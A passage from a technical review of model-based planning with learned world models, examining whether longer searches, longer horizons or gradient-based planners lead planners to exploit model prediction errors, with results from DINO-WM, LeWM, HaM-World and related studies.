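$$\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

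where both variances are taken over the candidates in one round. A slope of 0.85 means that the errors vary about 0.18 times as much as the real costs, and a slope of 0.44 means about 1.27 times as much. The ratio has grown sevenfold.

The growing similarity of the candidates could account for all of this. If the standard deviation of their real costs shrank by a factor of 2.7 while the errors stayed the same size, the slope would fall by exactly this much. But when Tian and colleagues penalized plans whose actions didn't match their predicted movements, the share was still 80% in round 20, which suggests that narrowing isn't the whole explanation. This evidence is inconclusive because the penalty changes which candidates survive and may also change how fast they converge.

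A share of 44% also can't explain by itself why success fell. Because the share is positive, a candidate with a lower predicted cost is on average really better than others in the same round, though by less than the model predicts. If that held for every problem, the search should still make progress, only more slowly. But 44% is an average, and the share may be negative for some problems, meaning that candidates with lower predicted costs are really worse. The model may also increasingly underestimate the cost of all the candidates as the search moves, which wouldn't show up in comparisons within one round.

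Tian and colleagues also compared the predicted costs of the successful plans that CEM abandoned with those of the failed plans that replaced them. The failed plan had the lower predicted cost in every case where they could compare the two, 61 on Wall and 21 on Cube. This rules out CEM having drifted to a plan with a higher predicted cost. The comparison shows little else, because predicted cost was falling steeply anyway and a later plan would usually have the lower one.

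Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found a similar weakening on PushT. They ranked CEM's candidates by predicted cost and by real cost, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For a LeWM model they had trained briefly themselves, agreement fell from 0.40 among the initial random candidates to 0.23 in the middle of the search and 0.04 among the final elites. These averages cover only 15 pairs of starts and goals, and candidates are harder to rank when they are nearly equal.

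Plans can still be good when agreement is weak at the end of a search. Wang and colleagues trained another version of the model with two extra objectives. Its final agreement was also about zero (−0.01), but with replanning it succeeded in 92.7% of episodes. By the last round, the candidates may all be good enough that it hardly matters which one the planner picks.

### The faulty positions on Wall

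The largest effects in the study come from the Wall environment, where the positions stored with DINO-WM's training images record only half the distance the agent moves in the images. For example, a plan whose actions add up to 10 units moves the agent 20 units in the images but 10 units in the position data.

The model learned both rates, and its predictions of position are wrong by half. The failed plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. The error probably affects the plan's score indirectly, by distorting the image features that the model predicts. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official score on Wall compares only image features.

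To test this explanation, Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model on them. With positions taken from the simulator, the success of CEM's final plan rose from 39% to 82%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. With positions read from the images, success was 85% and the adversarial rate 3%. To check that the extra training wasn't responsible, they ran a control on 50 problems, in which fine-tuning on the original, faulty positions gave 42% success, compared with 84% for the corrected ones.

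Once the positions were right, the success rate fell by at most four or five points between the best of the 30 search rounds and the last, compared with 17 for the released model. CEM's final success rate was 82% and its adversarial rate was 5%, which means it solved no more than about 86% of the problems across all rounds.

Limiting the size of the actions helped less. When Tian and colleagues restricted every action to the range of the training data, success on Wall rose to 52% and the adversarial rate fell to 37%. This is consistent with oversized actions being part of the problem, but many plans failed without them. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the training range before the restriction, and the restriction left the adversarial rate at 16%.

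Because of the defect, Wall is a poor guide to how much a longer search would hurt with sound training data. The result is still relevant, because a planner can exploit a model only where the model is wrong, and faulty recordings are a fairly common cause of model errors. The model's loss on held-out data looked normal, probably because the held-out recordings contain the same mistake. Someone who downloaded the model and ran the usual accuracy check would not have noticed the problem.

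It's less clear how much of the rest of the table the defect explains. Tian and colleagues tested the correction only with DINO-WM. JEPA-WM also had fairly high adversarial rates on Wall, and the defect could be responsible for those too if JEPA-WM was trained on the same recordings. It can't explain the results for LeWM on Cube and Reacher, which use different data, and no one has traced the cause of those results. Without Wall, the main evidence for a real decline is Cube, where success fell by four points.

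### Do other experiments show the same decline?

The study is a preprint from November 2026. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or a reply yet, and nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed the fault in the Wall recordings. Tian and colleagues cite a precedent from 2019, when Boney and colleagues showed a case where the real return fell as planning continued while the predicted return stayed high. The model in that case predicted the system's state directly, rather than image features.

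Chen also found better scores with worse results on PushT, using a small trained network that improves plans with gradients. The number of updates changed the outcome in only one scene. There, 4 updates gave a plan that succeeded, with a predicted cost of 19.7, and 8 or 12 updates gave one that failed, with a predicted cost of 10.3. With a related model in the same scene, the plan that succeeded had a predicted cost of 21.7 and the one that failed had 7.5.

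Huang's results on PushT show that a longer search can help substantially before any decline sets in. With LeWM and replanning, CEM succeeded in 15 of 32 trials after 5 rounds, 30 after 15 rounds and 29 after 30. The one-trial difference between 15 and 30 rounds is not evidence of harm. The apparent value of extra search depends on which run lengths are compared, since going from 5 to 30 rounds added 14 successes but going from 15 to 30 added none. In a second set of 32 trials, going from 5 to 15 rounds gained 12 successes and lost one.

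Lu and colleagues tested what happens when the planner has more candidates to choose from at the end of a search. They used the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWM on five tasks, including Wall and Cube. For each starting state, they executed 128 candidates from CEM's final round and compared choosing a candidate by its predicted cost with choosing by the cost of its actual outcome. As the number of available candidates grew, choices based on actual outcomes kept improving, while choices based on predictions levelled off.

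Errors in the model's predictions were the main obstacle. In 28% to 94% of the starting states, depending on the model and task, the planner chose a clearly inferior candidate when it would have chosen a nearly optimal one using real outcomes. In at most 20% of states, it would have chosen badly even with real outcomes, because the score ranked the wrong candidate highest. The prediction errors cancelled most of the benefit of having more candidates but didn't make the choices worse overall. Lu and colleagues also found no gain on PushT when they tripled CEM's samples in a further-trained LeWM model with replanning. Success was 89.6% before and 89.3% after.

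## Do longer planning horizons lower real returns?

A longer horizon changes the plans being searched, whereas more rounds or candidates only make the search of the same plans more thorough. This makes a fall in real returns harder to interpret when the horizon is lengthened. *HaM-World* (2026) gives an extreme example from Finger Spin, a task in which a simulated robot finger spins an object. With the same trained models, the agent's average return was 254 when the planner looked 6 steps ahead and 36 when it looked 20 steps ahead.

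A longer horizon lets the planner account for later rewards, but prediction errors accumulate over more steps, and the same number of samples has to cover a larger set of possible plans.

Of these three effects, only accumulated prediction error can lead to model exploitation. A planner that searches too thinly will produce poor plans even if its model is a perfect simulator. The fall in returns on Finger Spin could come from exploitation, thin search or both, and the returns alone don't show which.

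### A bound with a term for each effect

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analysed a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead and uses a learned value function, $\hat V$, to estimate all the reward that comes afterwards. It looks for the actions that maximize the predicted value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $s_H$ the state at the end of the plan. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent executes the first action and plans again. If $J^*$ is the highest return that any policy can achieve and $J_H$ is the planner's real return, then

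$$J^* - J_H \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[\,C + \frac{\epsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H \epsilon_v\right]$$

$$C = \epsilon_m R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t \;+\; \epsilon_m V_{\max}\, H \gamma^H$$

$R_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are upper limits on the reward and on the value estimate. The other symbols stand for errors:

- $\epsilon_m$ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state. It is 0 if the predicted and real probabilities agree everywhere, and 1 if they somewhere fail to overlap at all.
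- $\epsilon_p$ is the shortfall of the search, meaning how much better the best possible plan would score than the plan the planner found.
- $\epsilon_v$ is the value function's largest error in any state.

The three terms in the brackets therefore represent accumulated prediction error, insufficient search and the limited planning horizon. The last term shrinks quickly as the horizon grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 20 cuts the contribution of value errors by a factor of 22. A planner without a value function is the special case $\hat V = 0$. Its $\epsilon_v$ is as large as the highest value of any state, so a short horizon can lower its return far more.

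Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking ahead helps when the value function's errors outweigh the model's. But their bound gives less reason to avoid long horizons than one might expect. If $V_{\max}$ takes its largest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the contribution of model error simplifies to

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_m R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which doesn't depend on $H$ at all. The accumulated error grows with the horizon, but the factor in front of the brackets shrinks at the same rate. In that case, a longer horizon makes the bound worse only if the search gets worse.

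Model error does penalize long horizons when values are lower, for example because rewards are rare. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $V_{\max} = 20$, $\epsilon_m = 0.005$ and $\epsilon_v = 1$, and the search is perfect. The bound on the lost return is 60 for a horizon of 5 steps, 36 for 20 and 41 for 50. Halving the model error makes the bound slightly lower for 50 steps (21.9) than for 20 (22.5). The actual loss may be much smaller than these bounds.

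Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues had already found this dependence on model quality in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They varied the discount factor instead of the number of steps, since a planner with discount factor $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. They estimated models of small problems from limited data, found the best policy for each model at a given discount factor, and evaluated that policy in the real problem at the true, higher discount factor. The loss was U-shaped in the planning discount factor, because planning with a low value left out rewards that mattered and planning with a high value fitted the policy to errors in the model. The best discount factor, and therefore the best horizon, increased with more data.

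The problems were small enough to solve exactly, so limited search did not contribute to that result. It is therefore evidence that a longer horizon can lower real returns through model error alone. But those models were tables of estimated probabilities, so the result doesn't establish how large the effect is for neural networks that predict image features or robot movements.

### Falling returns at 20 steps

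*HaM-World* introduces a learned model for tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. Its planner, a version of CEM, adds up predicted rewards and a final value estimate, as in the bound above. With the trained model's weights fixed, the experimenters changed only the planning horizon.

| Task | Return at 6 steps (default) | Best return (horizon) | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
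|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16.3% |

Returns on Finger and Reacher fell by much more than they varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 14.1 and 7.5 at the default horizon. On Cheetah, the fall is only about twice the standard deviation. The gains at 12 and 14 steps are even less certain, because they are the best results among several horizons and so are likely to be overestimates.

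*HaM-World* attributes the pattern to a trade-off between planning further ahead and predicting accurately. However, the planner drew 128 candidates in each of 6 rounds at every horizon, so it also searched longer plans less thoroughly. A plan grows from 36 numbers to 120 for Cheetah, which has six motors, from 12 to 40 for Finger and Reacher, which have two each, and from 6 to 20 for Cartpole.

If having too few samples fully explained the losses, we might expect Cheetah to lose the most, but it lost less than Finger and Reacher. This isn't conclusive, because a poor plan may do less harm in some tasks than in others. The planner also tried action sequences from a trained policy, which may have partly made up for having too few samples.

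Prediction error fits the results a little better. At 20 steps, the model's error was 7.3 on Cartpole, 9.5 on Cheetah, 11.6 on Finger and 14.1 on Reacher. Cartpole, which had the lowest error, was the only task that gained, and Cheetah, which had the next lowest, lost the least. But Reacher had the highest error and lost far less than Finger. The errors may also not be comparable across tasks, because they are distances in feature spaces that the model learned separately for each task.

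Training also favoured the default horizon. The training sequences were only 8 steps long, so the model was never trained to predict 20 steps ahead. The planner had used 6-step plans to collect the training data, and the policy that supplied some of its candidates had learned to imitate the resulting actions. A model trained with a 20-step planner might do better at 20 steps.

The experiment varied the planning horizon only for HaM-World. Testing a rival model, TD-MPC2, in the same way would help show whether growing error caused the decline in returns. On Finger, TD-MPC2's error grew only from 3.5 at 3 steps to 3.9 at 20, while HaM-World's grew from 0.7 to 11.6. If growing error was the cause, TD-MPC2's returns should fall less at long horizons.

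Some evidence suggests that lower error leads to better choices at short horizons. HaM-World and TD-MPC2 ranked the same 64 action sequences from 600 saved states. HaM-World, which has the lower error at short horizons, picked the best sequence 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2. HaM-World has the larger error at 20 steps, so repeating the test at that horizon would show whether its advantage disappears.

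In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Wang, Bao and colleagues gave several planners the same number of candidate sequences at different horizons. Longer horizons often lowered returns, and horizons of about 20 to 40 steps worked best with both learned models and the exact dynamics. They attributed this "planning horizon dilemma" to the search, because the space of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. A planner that uses exact dynamics has no prediction errors to exploit, so a fall like the one in HaM-World's table can occur without exploitation.

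### Rising success at 30 steps

Alrasheed and colleagues found that a much longer horizon helped. Their planner controlled a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Given a picture of the completed task, it searched for actions whose predicted results came closest to that picture. An expert program needed 16 to 53 control steps to finish these tasks, so a 5-step plan could not reach the goal from the start.

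| Replanning | Horizon | Candidates per round | Success | Episodes gained / lost against 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 5 | 100 | 30.3% | |
| Every step | 30 | 17 | 46.6% | 57 / 5 |
| Every step | 30 | 100 | 51.6% | 70 / 2 |
| None | 5 | 100 | 22.5% | |
| None | 30 | 100 | 35.9% | 58 / 15 |

Each row covers 320 episodes. The planner with 17 candidates used about as much computation as the 5-step planner, since it simulated fewer plans but ran each one for more steps. It had to set 240 numbers in each 30-step plan and drew only 51 samples per decision over its three rounds, yet it clearly beat the 5-step planner. Starting each search from the previous plan gave it some help.

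Results did not improve in every case. Without replanning, success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35% when the horizon grew from 5 steps to 30. That is a net loss of 10 out of 20 episodes, so this task accounts for at least 10 of the 15 episodes lost in the last row.

Exploitation is a plausible cause here, though nobody has tested it. The planner scored each plan by the predicted state closest to the goal, whichever step it occurred at. A 30-step plan has 30 predicted states, compared with 5 in a 5-step plan, so a prediction error has more chances to produce a misleadingly good score.

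Results were also more mixed when the goal picture came from a different episode, in which the objects could be in different places. With replanning, success still rose from 24.7% to 32.2%, but five tasks got worse while seven improved.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested a planner on eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead, lengthening its horizon from 5 to 20. When they cut the number of candidates from 100 to 25 to keep computation constant, success at opening a drawer fell from 100% to 75%. With 100 candidates at the longer horizon, success returned to 100%. More search should not have reversed the drop if exploitation had caused it.

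### Why a short horizon can fail with a perfect model

Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. The planner still looked 5 steps ahead, but its targets now came from an expert's run through the same episode. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the targets were 5 steps away and in 41% when they were 20 steps away. Prediction error could not have caused this drop, because the simulator predicts every outcome exactly.

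The problem comes from scoring plans by their distance to a target, because good actions don't always bring the state closer to it. A robot may first have to move its gripper away from the target to get into position for a grasp. If the plan ends before the grasp, this detour worsens its score. When the target is far away, useful and useless plans can also end at similar distances from it, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them.

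Stronger search doesn't help when the planning horizon is too short. On three tasks that the 5-step planner always failed, searching ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 episodes. In terms of the bound, the planner reduced its search error but still failed because it looked only five steps ahead.

Bringing the target closer worked better than extending the horizon. Using the learned model with a 5-step horizon and replanning, the planner succeeded in 30% of episodes when its target was a picture of the finished task, and in 76% when it had intermediate targets 5 steps ahead. It solved 146 episodes that it had previously failed, and still solved all the others it had solved before. However, the intermediate targets came from an expert who had already solved the same episode, so a robot facing a new task would need another way to find them.

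A test of how the model ranks action sequences supports the same conclusion. At various points in expert demonstrations, Alrasheed and colleagues compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. When the target was 20 steps away and the horizon was 5, the model rated 33% of the random sequences above the expert's. On the drawer-closing task, it rated 75% of them above the expert's, which is worse than chance. With a 20-step horizon, it rated none of them above the expert's on any of the four tasks tested. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which a 5-step horizon gave reliable rankings.

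This ranking test is weak evidence about exploitation because it compares an expert's actions with random alternatives, while a planner compares plans that a search has already selected for their high scores. When Alrasheed and colleagues made the alternatives harder by slightly altering the expert's actions, the model was less reliable. Over 30 steps, it ranked 6.5% of the sequences with moderate changes above the expert's, and 21.6% of those with smaller changes. No search had optimized even these sequences to exploit the model's errors.

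Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) also examined longer rollouts in *VIGOR*. They trained a model to make consistent predictions when the background, lighting or colours of a scene changed, and they report that its predictions remained consistent for up to 10 steps. Consistent predictions can still be wrong, so this doesn't show that a planner can safely look 10 steps ahead.

*HaM-World* and Alrasheed and colleagues may have reached opposite results because their planners had different information about what happens after the horizon. HaM-World's planner had a learned value function to estimate later rewards, so it had less to gain from looking further ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues' robot-arm planner had only the distance to a picture of the goal, and a short horizon left out the steps needed to reach it. We would expect this difference from Sikchi and colleagues' bound, although their analysis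 applies to rewards, not distances between images.

### How to isolate exploitation

The clearest test would repeat the comparison from *IMWM* at every horizon, running the same planner with the learned model and then with the exact simulator, with everything else unchanged. If real returns fell by a similar amount in both cases as the horizon grew, the cause would be too little search or a misleading score. If they fell only with the learned model, the cause would be prediction error.

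Alrasheed and colleagues came close to this on the eight tasks with targets 20 steps ahead:

| Horizon | Candidates per round | Success with learned model | Success with exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 25 | 29.4% | 46.3% |
| 20 | 100 | 36.9% | 55.0% |

At the same amount of computation, the longer horizon added 12.5 percentage points with the learned model and 42.5 with the simulator. Prediction error may have removed much of the potential gain without turning it into a loss. But the planner with the learned model scored plans by comparing image features, while the one with the simulator compared the true positions of the hand and objects. The learned model even did better than the simulator at 5 steps, which suggests that the difference in scoring mattered a great deal. A fair comparison would pass the simulator's images through the same encoder and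 use the same distance measure, as in *IMWM*.

If longer horizons lowered real returns only with the learned model, that still wouldn't show that stronger search lowers them. Accumulated model errors might make the ranking of plans noisier, and more search could still help. The experimenter would also have to vary the number of samples at each horizon. If more samples raised returns with the simulator but lowered them with the learned model, the stronger search would be finding plans whose returns the model overestimates.

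The last two rows of the table give a rough version of this check at 20 steps. Quadrupling the candidates raised success by 7.5 points with the learned model and by 8.7 with the simulator. The learned model's gain is uncertain because it amounts to only 12 more successes in 160 episodes, but there is no sign that the stronger search did harm. On the 16 tasks with a 30-step horizon and replanning, increasing the candidates from 17 to 100 also raised success, from 46.6% to 51.6%.

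The same check would be much more informative on Finger Spin, where returns fell so far. At 20 steps, HaM-World's default search would need about 15,000 simulator steps per decision, two and a half times as many as Alrasheed and colleagues used in their largest simulator search. If planning with the exact simulator also produced a return near 36, the planner would need more samples or a better score, and a more accurate model wouldn't help.

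## Is gradient-based planning more prone to exploit the model?

CEM uses a model only to score plans. A gradient-based planner also uses the gradient of the score, which shows how to change every action in a plan at once to raise it. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, 2019) suspected that this more efficient search is also more likely to find plans whose predicted returns are too high. They suggested that this may be why researchers seldom planned with gradients, even though gradients are standard for training neural networks.

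A gradient-based planner can also fail without exploiting the model. It may get stuck at a plan that no small change improves, or its gradients may be too erratic to follow. The plan then usually scores poorly in the model too, whereas a plan that exploits the model scores well there but fails in the real environment. A low success rate alone doesn't show whether the planner exploited the model.

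### Backpropagation through an unrolled model

To predict where a plan leads, the planner unrolls the model, computing $\hat z_t = f(\hat z_{t-1}, a_t)$ for each action in turn. Backpropagation then works back from the predicted cost, $C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$, to each action by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t} = 2(\hat z_H - z_g)^\top J_H J_{H-1} \cdots J_{t+1} B_t$$

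The matrix $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the $k$th prediction with respect to its input state, and $B_t$ contains those of the $t$th prediction with respect to the action. An early action affects the cost only through all the later predictions, so its gradient contains a long product of matrices. In a 25-step plan, the effect of changing the first action grows about 80-fold by the end if each step enlarges small changes by 20%, and falls to about 0.5% of its original size if each step shrinks them by 20%.

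*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* proves that if the actions in a linear system can influence a direction that grows by a factor of $\lambda > 1$ at every step, the curvature of the cost grows at least in proportion to $\lambda^{2(H-1)}$, where $H$ is the planning horizon. With $\lambda = 1.1$, this lower bound is about 2,000 times as high for 50 steps as for 10, and the planner has to take much smaller gradient steps to remain stable. The proof assumes no model error, so gradient-based planning can break down at long horizons even in an exact simulator.

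A learned model adds errors in the slopes. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between the predicted next state and the recorded one, which checks predictions at recorded states and actions but never compares the model's slopes with the real ones. A model can therefore predict well and still have badly wrong slopes, as in the earlier example of a tiny error that oscillates rapidly. The recordings may not even contain the information needed to learn the right slopes. If a demonstrator always turned right at a certain corner, the recordings don't include what happens after turning left, but the network still has a slope there and the planner follows it.

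*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared gradients from a learned model with gradients from the exact simulator on a simple pendulum task. With the simulator, the gradients became more variable at longer horizons, but the ratio of signal (the squared average gradient) to noise (the variance) stayed stable. With the learned model, the variance grew much more. For an older planner called Grad-MPC, the ratio dropped sharply beyond 10 steps. So the learned model made the gradients less reliable on this task. This alone isn't evidence of exploitation, because a planner that follows noisy gradients may not even raise its predicted return.

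### A chemical reactor and a running robot

Boney and colleagues showed that planning can exploit a learned model, using a simulated chemical reactor with three control valves. They trained a recurrent network on about 500,000 recorded steps of the reactor running under conventional controllers. They then planned 300 steps (30 hours) ahead to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour as fast as possible. The search started from the valve settings the conventional controllers would have chosen.

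After 10,000 steps of Adam, a gradient method, the plan changed the valves abruptly, and the real outcome was far from the predicted one. The pressure exceeded its safety limit. The paper's main text gives that limit as 300 kPa, but this is probably an error for the 3,000 kPa in its appendix, since the target pressure was 2,850 kPa.

This is close to a clean test of whether more search does harm, because the model and the problem stayed the same and the search began from a workable plan. But it covers only one planning problem and compares only the first plan with the last, so it doesn't show how many of the 10,000 steps were useful before the plan got worse.

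In an earlier example from 2017, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch used temporal segment models, which predict a sequence of future states at once, and found plans that moved objects without touching them.

Boney and colleagues also tested Adam and CEM on two standard control tasks, using models from the first five episodes of training. In Cartpole, where one motor moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, predicted rewards matched real ones with both planners. In Half-cheetah, where six motors make a two-legged robot run, Adam found plans with high predicted rewards and much lower real ones. CEM did the same to a lesser extent.

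They concluded that exploitation is mainly a problem when there are many actions to control. A Cartpole plan of 25 steps has 25 numbers, while a Half-cheetah plan of 30 steps has 180. However, the Cartpole model was already very good after a few episodes, so the planner had few errors to exploit. The reactor doesn't fully fit the explanation either, because it has only three valves and far more training data. Its plan has 900 numbers, though, so the size of the whole plan may matter more than the number of controls at each step.

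In a further test on Half-cheetah, the agent replanned after every action. Boney and colleagues trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each and ran five test episodes per model. A PETS model is an ensemble of networks that also estimate their own uncertainty. Two of the four planners penalized unfamiliar plans.

| Planner | Average real return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 2,865 |
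| CEM with penalty | 12,967 | 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 | 2,716 |

Adam without the penalty drove the simulator into unstable states, so there is no return for it. This failure is consistent with model exploitation, especially since the penalty prevented it, but Boney and colleagues did not give predicted returns for this test. CEM also had an advantage because it had chosen the actions during training, so the models were probably most accurate for the kinds of plans it proposes. The penalty's 2,000-point benefit for CEM is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard deviation of either result and each average covers only 15 episodes.

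### How the penalty works

The penalty comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. Boney and colleagues cut the recordings into short windows of consecutive observations and actions, added random noise to each window and trained the network to restore the original. Their aim was to reward plans that resemble the recordings:

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G + \alpha \sum_\tau \log p(x_\tau)$$

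Here $G$ is the predicted return, $x_\tau$ is one window of the plan, $p(x_\tau)$ is its probability density in past data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating $p$ is difficult for long windows, but a gradient-based planner only needs the slope of its logarithm. A result from the theory of denoising supplies this. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the best possible denoiser $g$ satisfies

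$$g(x) = x + \sigma_n^2 \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p(x)$$

where $p$ is now the density of the noisy data. The correction $g(x) - x$ therefore points towards more familiar windows. In their experiments, Boney and colleagues subtracted the squared size of the correction from the predicted return:

$$G_{\text{reg}} = G - \alpha \sum_\tau \lVert g(x_\tau) - x_\tau \rVert^2$$

For example, suppose each window is a single number, the recorded values follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best denoiser then multiplies its input by 0.8. Before weighting by $\alpha$, the penalty is 0.04 for a typical value of 1 and 1.0 for an unusual value of 5.

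With the penalty, the reactor plan reached the production target faster than the conventional controllers did, and the real outcome stayed close to the prediction.

A planner might also exploit errors in the penalty network. Boney and colleagues argue that it won't, because a denoiser represents the slope of the log density directly. But this argument covers only a planner that uses the denoiser's correction as the slope. The version they ran also differentiates through the denoiser. They found that it worked just as well, so the support for that version is experimental.

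The choice of penalty mattered. On Half-cheetah, a simpler penalty based on a single Gaussian distribution consistently led Adam to poor plans. The denoising penalty discourages the agent from trying anything new. Agents that used it throughout training learned quickly but stopped improving after about 10 episodes.

### Training the model for the planner

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) retrained the model instead of restraining the planner. They first measured how much the original DINO-WM model underestimated the cost of each planner's plans during the search, by subtracting predicted cost from real cost. On 50 PointMaze problems, gradient-based planning lowered the predicted cost but not the real cost, so the gap grew. CEM lowered both, with practically no gap.

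Agrawal and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of gradient-based planning and CEM on one latent world model, but they show the gap between the two only for PointMaze, a favourable task for CEM. Tian and colleagues found no adversarial CEM plans on PointMaze but many on Wall.

They tried two ways of retraining. In the first, online world modelling, they planned with gradients, executed the plans in the simulator and added the real outcomes to the training data. The model could then learn what happens in the states the planner reaches.

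The second, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. It looks for small changes to recorded states and actions that most increase the prediction error, and trains the model on those:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_z| \le \epsilon_z,\; |\delta_a| \le \epsilon_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2\right]$$

The limits $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ keep each change small. Solving the inner maximization exactly would be slow, so the method starts from a random change and takes one step in the direction that increases the error.

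The target $z_{t+1}$ stays the same even though the changed action would lead to a slightly different state, so the model doesn't learn what that action would do. The training instead penalizes predictions that shift sharply in response to small changes, which makes the predicted cost smoother as a function of the actions.

The table gives success rates over 50 problems per task. All planners replanned during execution. Gradient-based planning took 100 Adam steps per search, and CEM drew 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds.

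| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, after online training | Gradient, after adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

On two further tasks, moving a rope and a pile of particles, Agrawal and colleagues measured how closely the result matched the target shape, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adversarial training raised the gradient-based planner's score from 17.7 to 39.5 for the rope and from 74.1 to 78.7 for the particles. CEM scored 39.5 and 80.3 with the original models. With LeWM, adversarial training also improved gradient-based planning from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

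A difference of 16 percentage points is only eight problems out of 50, so single comparisons are uncertain, but adversarial training helped on all six tasks. It also narrowed the gap on PointMaze. We can't tell whether it fixed a weakness specific to gradients, because Agrawal and colleagues report CEM on these tasks only with the original models, and a model that is better near the recorded data would help CEM too.

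Online training didn't narrow the gap on PointMaze, but it raised success by 20 points. With replanning, an agent can evidently do better even when individual plans are as overrated as before. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one pass over 500 to 6,000 new trajectories per task. Boney and colleagues' agents similarly retrained the model on real outcomes, but did so after each of many episodes. On Half-cheetah, Adam without a penalty still failed completely in the early episodes.

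### Blocking gradients through the states

An ordinary gradient-based planner changes only the actions. GRASP, the planner that *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* introduces, also treats the intermediate states as adjustable. It doesn't have to unroll the model, and it looks for states and actions that agree with each other at every step:

$$\min_{s,\,a}\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

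The planner fixes the first state at the current state and the last at the goal. It can compute all the terms in parallel and avoids long products of derivatives.

But a planner that can adjust imagined states can easily exploit the model. It can alter a state slightly, so that it no longer matches any real scene, until the model predicts that the goal comes next. The paper shows three examples in which the state was far from the goal, but a tiny alteration made the model predict arrival in one step with all actions set to zero. This is more like an attack on an image classifier than ordinary planning is, because the planner edits the network's image features directly as well as the actions.

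GRASP therefore treats $s_t$ as a constant when it differentiates $f(s_t, a_t)$. Gradients still reach the action and the following state, but the planner can no longer use the model's gradient with respect to $s_t$ to find a misleading state. With this change alone, plans would stay close to where they started, so GRASP also adds a reward based on how close each one-step prediction is to the goal. It adds random noise to the states to help the search escape dead ends, such as a straight path through a wall.

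The paper proves that if a differentiable score ignores the model's gradients with respect to states, its optima cannot be exactly the physically consistent plans. To compensate for blocking these gradients, GRASP does a short run of ordinary gradient descent through the unrolled model every 100 optimization steps. On PushT with 40-step plans, GRASP succeeded in 59.0% of trials, compared with 1.6% without the ordinary gradient steps and 46.6% without the block on state gradients.

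| PushT horizon | CEM | Ordinary gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 steps | 30.2% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| 60 steps | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 80 steps | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

The paper measures success "under the learned world model", so its success rates can't show whether GRASP's plans work better in the environment. They do show that the search often failed. At 80 steps, ordinary gradient descent found a plan that reached the goal in the model's predictions in only 6.4% of trials. A planner that could exploit the model freely would score close to 100% on this measure.

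Poor optimization may also explain some failures at shorter horizons. When plans were evaluated in the learned model, ordinary gradient descent failed 12% of PushT trials at 20 steps and 31% at 30. Agrawal and colleagues set PushT goals 25 steps away and found that gradient-based planning failed 24% of problems in the simulator. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including replanning, but poor optimization could account for much of that 24%.

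### A single gradient step

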